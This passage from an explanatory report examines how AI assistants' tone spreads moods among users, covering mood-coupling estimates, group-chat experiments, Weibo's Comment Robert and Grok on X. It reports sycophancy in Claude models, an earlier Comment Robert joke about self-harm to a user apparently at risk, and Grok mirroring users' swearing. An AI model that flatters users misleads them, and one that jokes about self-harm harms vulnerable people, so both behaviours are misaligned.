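The American laws apply when a user says something about suicide or self-harm. The Chinese draft would require a service to judge moods that the user may never have stated, which it would sometimes get wrong. The draft would also affect the slow loop by barring providers from training on users' conversations without separate consent. California's law lets the company decide the assistant's ordinary tone and the use of ratings in training.

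### The cost of a steadier tone

An assistant that doesn't follow its users' moods can seem not to care about them. Anthropic found signs of this trade-off when it asked newer models to continue old conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of cases and Opus 4.5 in only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but found that this "can sometimes feel excessive to the user". It had reduced the tendency in Opus, accepting some sycophancy in this test in exchange for a friendlier manner.

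Users' complaints about GPT-5, which was reportedly colder, support the same conclusion. A user who feels dismissed may stop mentioning the problem, or take it to a companion app with fewer safeguards. The developer would then see fewer distressing conversations and could mistake the drop for success.

An assistant that replies calmly can also miss a user's distress altogether. Soligo and colleagues doubt that showing almost no emotion is the right goal, even for an assistant under attack. When a user is in despair, a level tone is safe only if the assistant still acknowledges what the user has said.

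False alarms are common when the condition is rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught every one of them and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real case. Many of the wrongly flagged users would be tired, joking or writing fiction, and a reply that steered them towards a helpline could make them feel that the assistant hadn't listened.

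An assistant can avoid some of this downside by acknowledging an emotion without mirroring or validating it. It can tell the user whose colleague took credit for their work that this sounds painful, while keeping an even tone and saying that it has heard only one side. A developer could train for acknowledgment, mirroring and validation separately, but not from a thumbs-up alone, which shows only that the user liked the reply as a whole.

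## One assistant with many users at once

In most deployments, an assistant that millions of people use at once doesn't connect them as a social network would. The model stays fixed during use and each chat has its own input, so if one user rages at the assistant, none of that rage reaches another user who opens a chat a minute later. By contrast, a call-centre worker who has just been through a shouting match may be short with the next caller.

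One user's mood can therefore reach another through an assistant only if something carries it, such as a thread they share with the assistant or a bot's posts that others can read. Later training on users' reactions can also carry it, but more slowly. Users also take moods out of a chat themselves. In the experiment by Bernays and colleagues, people who blamed ChatGPT may have done this when they wrote to a subordinate.

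Users' moods can also change at the same time without spreading from one user to another. For example, when a developer releases a model with a colder tone, millions of people encounter it on the same day.

### Five people sharing an assistant

Suppose five colleagues share a thread with an assistant whose tone follows the average of theirs. One of them gets angry, and their tone drops by 5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, which lowers the average by 1. With a coupling of 0.35 in each direction, which Heffner and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 and its users, the assistant's tone drops by 0.35. That in turn lowers the tone of each of the other four colleagues by about 0.12.

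The four also read the angry message itself. If it affected them as strongly as a message from the assistant does, each would fall by 1.75 points, about 14 times as far.

| What the assistant follows | Fall in the assistant's tone | Fall in each other member's tone, through the assistant alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 5 people | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Average of 20 people | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Only the angry person | 1.75 | 0.61 |

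The last row may be closer to real group chats, where an assistant often answers one person's message. Even then, most of the effect on the others comes from the angry colleague.

An assistant could matter more in a group that is already close to a spiral. The couples equations can include the members' influence on each other, again using the numbers for GPT-4. Without an assistant, a shared bad mood grows if the other members' combined influence on each person is above 0.79. With an assistant that mirrors the group's average mood, that threshold drops to about 0.64.

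All these numbers come from private chats, and they can't all apply to a group. If each person reacted to each of the four others with a coupling of 0.35, the combined influence would be 1.4, and any shared bad mood would keep getting worse, with or without an assistant. Groups rarely behave like that, so people probably react less strongly than this to each other's messages, or pay attention to only some of them.

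### How one member can change a group's mood

*The Ripple Effect* (Barsade, 2002), the classic experiment on group contagion, put 94 business students into 29 small groups, which had to divide a pot of bonus money among imaginary employees. Each group also included a drama student who posed as a participant and always spoke first. Depending on the group, the drama student acted cheerful, calm and warm, irritable, or sluggish and gloomy.

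Students' moods rose by an average of 0.41 points on a nine-point scale with a pleasant actor and fell by 0.26 with an unpleasant one. Raters who watched videos of the students, without seeing the actor, also found those with the pleasant actor more cheerful. Barsade had expected unpleasant moods to spread more than pleasant ones, but found no significant difference. Students who caught a positive mood also cooperated more and had less conflict.

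The actor opened with the same words in every group, so the mood must have spread largely through face, voice and posture. The text negotiations run by Cheshin's team suggest that mood can spread through writing too, at least when people believe the writer is a person.

*Generative Intelligence Systems in the Flow of Group Emotions* (Koch, Nahulan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network of assistants that would manage a group's mood, citing Barsade's study. Each assistant would classify its own user's mood and share the result with the others. The system would work out the prevailing mood, and the assistants would then coordinate encouragement, sympathy or gentle humour.

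The abstract says the paper includes experimental results, but it contains none. The paper describes the system's components, several ways of connecting people and assistants, and imagined uses such as customer service and healthcare. The design comes from a pending patent application assigned to IBM. In a passage about Barsade's study, the paper also says that negative emotions often spread more strongly and quickly than positive ones, but the study did not find this.

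If a company built such a system, it would supply the shared state that separate chats lack. In one proposed arrangement, each assistant serves one person privately but exchanges mood readings with the others in the background. One user's sadness could then change the reply a stranger receives. Koch and colleagues want to use this exchange to contain bad moods, but a wrong reading of the group's mood would also spread to everyone in it.

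### Assistants in group chats

Several recent experiments have put an assistant into a live discussion between people, mostly to see whether the group decides better or hears more views. Their measures provide little information about mood.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) comes closest to measuring mood. It asked people whether they would rather repeat a task with the same group or a random one, and between 77% and 80% chose the same group, whether a person, a model or no one had guided the discussion. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) recruited 414 people in 138 groups and sorted their messages into categories such as asking for information and agreeing on a candidate, but no category recorded emotion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to allocate money to charity. Chats with an assistant had more messages, but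 only because the assistant wrote messages too.

An assistant can also change how people in a group treat each other's contributions. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, ran a four-day experiment with 221 students in nine discussion threads. Without AI participants, 63% of the students got no reply to anything they wrote. With AI participants, the figure was 27% or 21%, depending on whether the AI had a persona based on real forum users. Being ignored is unpleasant, so an assistant could improve a group's mood by answering people, whatever its tone.

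To test whether an assistant passes moods between people, researchers would have to hide one person's message from the others. One member of a group could write to the assistant privately, in an angry or a neutral tone, while the others saw only what the assistant then posted in the shared thread. If the others' moods fell after the angry version, only the assistant could have passed the mood on. No one seems to have run such an experiment.

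### Comment Robert on Weibo

Public bots offer more data. Weibo's chatbot Comment Robert comments, uninvited, on randomly chosen users' posts. It became popular in early 2024 and had more than 1.7 million followers by June 2025. Recipients share screenshots of its comments in a community called the Robert Victims Alliance, which has over 390,000 members.

In *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected about 4,100 of these submissions from 2024, of which 3,946 were usable. They split each into the original post, Robert's comment and any reaction from the user, and used programs to score the text for sentiment and toxicity.

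Robert's comments were mostly gentle and playful, and their average scores for toxicity and insult were low. Many users responded affectionately, with nicknames such as "little radish head", but others were angry or disappointed, often because the comment seemed sarcastic or insincere. The paper opens with a user who hopes to win concert tickets and gets the reply, "May every city on your music map be marked 'sold out'." A program that scores words could easily miss that this reply is hurtful. It could also miss much worse replies, such as a joke about self-harm that an earlier version of Robert made to a user who appeared to be at risk.

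In many cases, a user posted something gloomy, Robert left an upbeat comment, and the user then reacted more cheerfully. Chen and colleagues suggest that Robert may sometimes help regulate emotion, but the paper gives no figures for how often this sequence occurred. It is at least as likely that the tone changed because the user was writing a different kind of text. A caption for a funny screenshot will usually be more cheerful than a complaint about exams, even if the writer is still dreading the exams.

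Some users moved the other way, from a cheerful post to an angry reaction, although Robert's comment had scored as positive. That isn't contagion.

The sample also favours comments that somebody found worth sharing, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The study covers only the reactions of the person Robert answered, not those of other people who could read the comments, so it can't show a mood passing from one user to another.

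### Grok and its small audiences

On the social network X, users can call xAI's chatbot Grok into a public conversation by tagging it. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collects 182,707 such threads from March to October 2025. A program flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, as toxic. The researchers read these replies and found that the toxicity commonly came from Grok playing a character at a user's request or picking up the user's own slang and swearing.

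The second cause is mirroring, but not necessarily of anger. In one example, a user swore at Grok, which swore too while explaining some chemistry in a friendly way. The program mainly detected crude language, so it would have missed a reply that was cold or irritated but polite. X may also have removed the worst replies before the researchers collected the threads.

Even an angry reply from Grok would usually have few readers. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 requests to Grok and its replies from the first three months after X integrated it. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Most requests came inside existing threads, where casual readers are less likely to see the answer.

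In the threads that Migliarini and colleagues collected, Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes. With a median of zero, an average that high means that a few replies get most of the attention, although the two figures come from somewhat different samples. Grok's posts also drew 37.5% fewer replies than human posts in the same thread. On Weibo, anger spread through long chains of reposts, and a bot whose typical post gets no response is unlikely to start one.

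The two studies put limits on how far a bot's tone can usually spread, but they don't show how it affects the people it reaches, because neither measured readers' moods.

### Calm chats with hostile users

Even if assistants can't pass moods on directly, they might still change how a user treats other people afterwards. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 893 Reddit users who had recently posted a toxic comment that moderators removed. Some chatted privately with a GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 bot that tried to get them to reflect on their behaviour. A control group agreed to take part but had no chat.

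The bots replied calmly when people insulted them. Some users calmed down, and some apologised or asked for advice. Hostility appeared in 29% of conversations with the first set of bots and 11% with the second, which was more casual and dwelt less on the removed comment. But the researchers had also changed the invitation, which may have attracted different people.

Over the following four weeks, the users who had chatted were not significantly less toxic in public than the control group. Their exposure was small, since the median conversation had only three messages from each side. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a calm assistant would make its users calmer with everybody else.

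### The same tone for everyone

A popular assistant also risks making people sound alike, because it uses the same even, cheerful tone with everybody. This is the opposite of contagion between users, in which one person's anger reaches many others.

Models on their own do tend towards such a tone. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha's *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts. It found that negative posts drew many more replies than others, but most of the replies were neutral. *MoltNet* (2026) found much less anger on Moltbook than on Reddit, and no sign that conflict grew in the replies. Bian and colleagues suggest, however, that agents in simulated group chats can reinforce each other's positive tone.

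The agents also repeat each other's ideas. When Chakraborty and colleagues had models continue real Reddit discussions, the average similarity between comments was 0.54, compared with 0.23 for the original human comments. Giving the models varied personas only reduced the similarity to 0.46.

However, people who talk with these models do not necessarily become more alike. In the experiment with 221 students, the similarity between the students' own contributions fell from 0.40 to about 0.30 when AI participants joined, perhaps because the AI gave them more to respond to. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports a similar benefit from a bot that raised arguments the group had not yet considered.

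These results concern ideas, and people could discuss more topics while their tone became more uniform. But the couples equations give some reason to doubt that their moods would converge. Suppose two users have set points of 3 and 5, and each talks separately to an assistant with a set point of 7. With the numbers for GPT-4, the users settle at 3.6 and 6.1. Both are more cheerful, but the gap has grown from 2 points to about 2.5, because the assistant answers the gloomier user more gloomily. If it ignored their moods and always wrote at 7, the gap would stay at 2. The equations assume that a given tone shifts everyone's mood by the same amount. If people's moods move towards the tone they read, a single tone would narrow the gap.

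The experiments also can't detect whether separate discussions become more alike. An assistant that raised the same three counterarguments in every discussion would make each discussion more varied, but it would also make the discussions more similar to each other.
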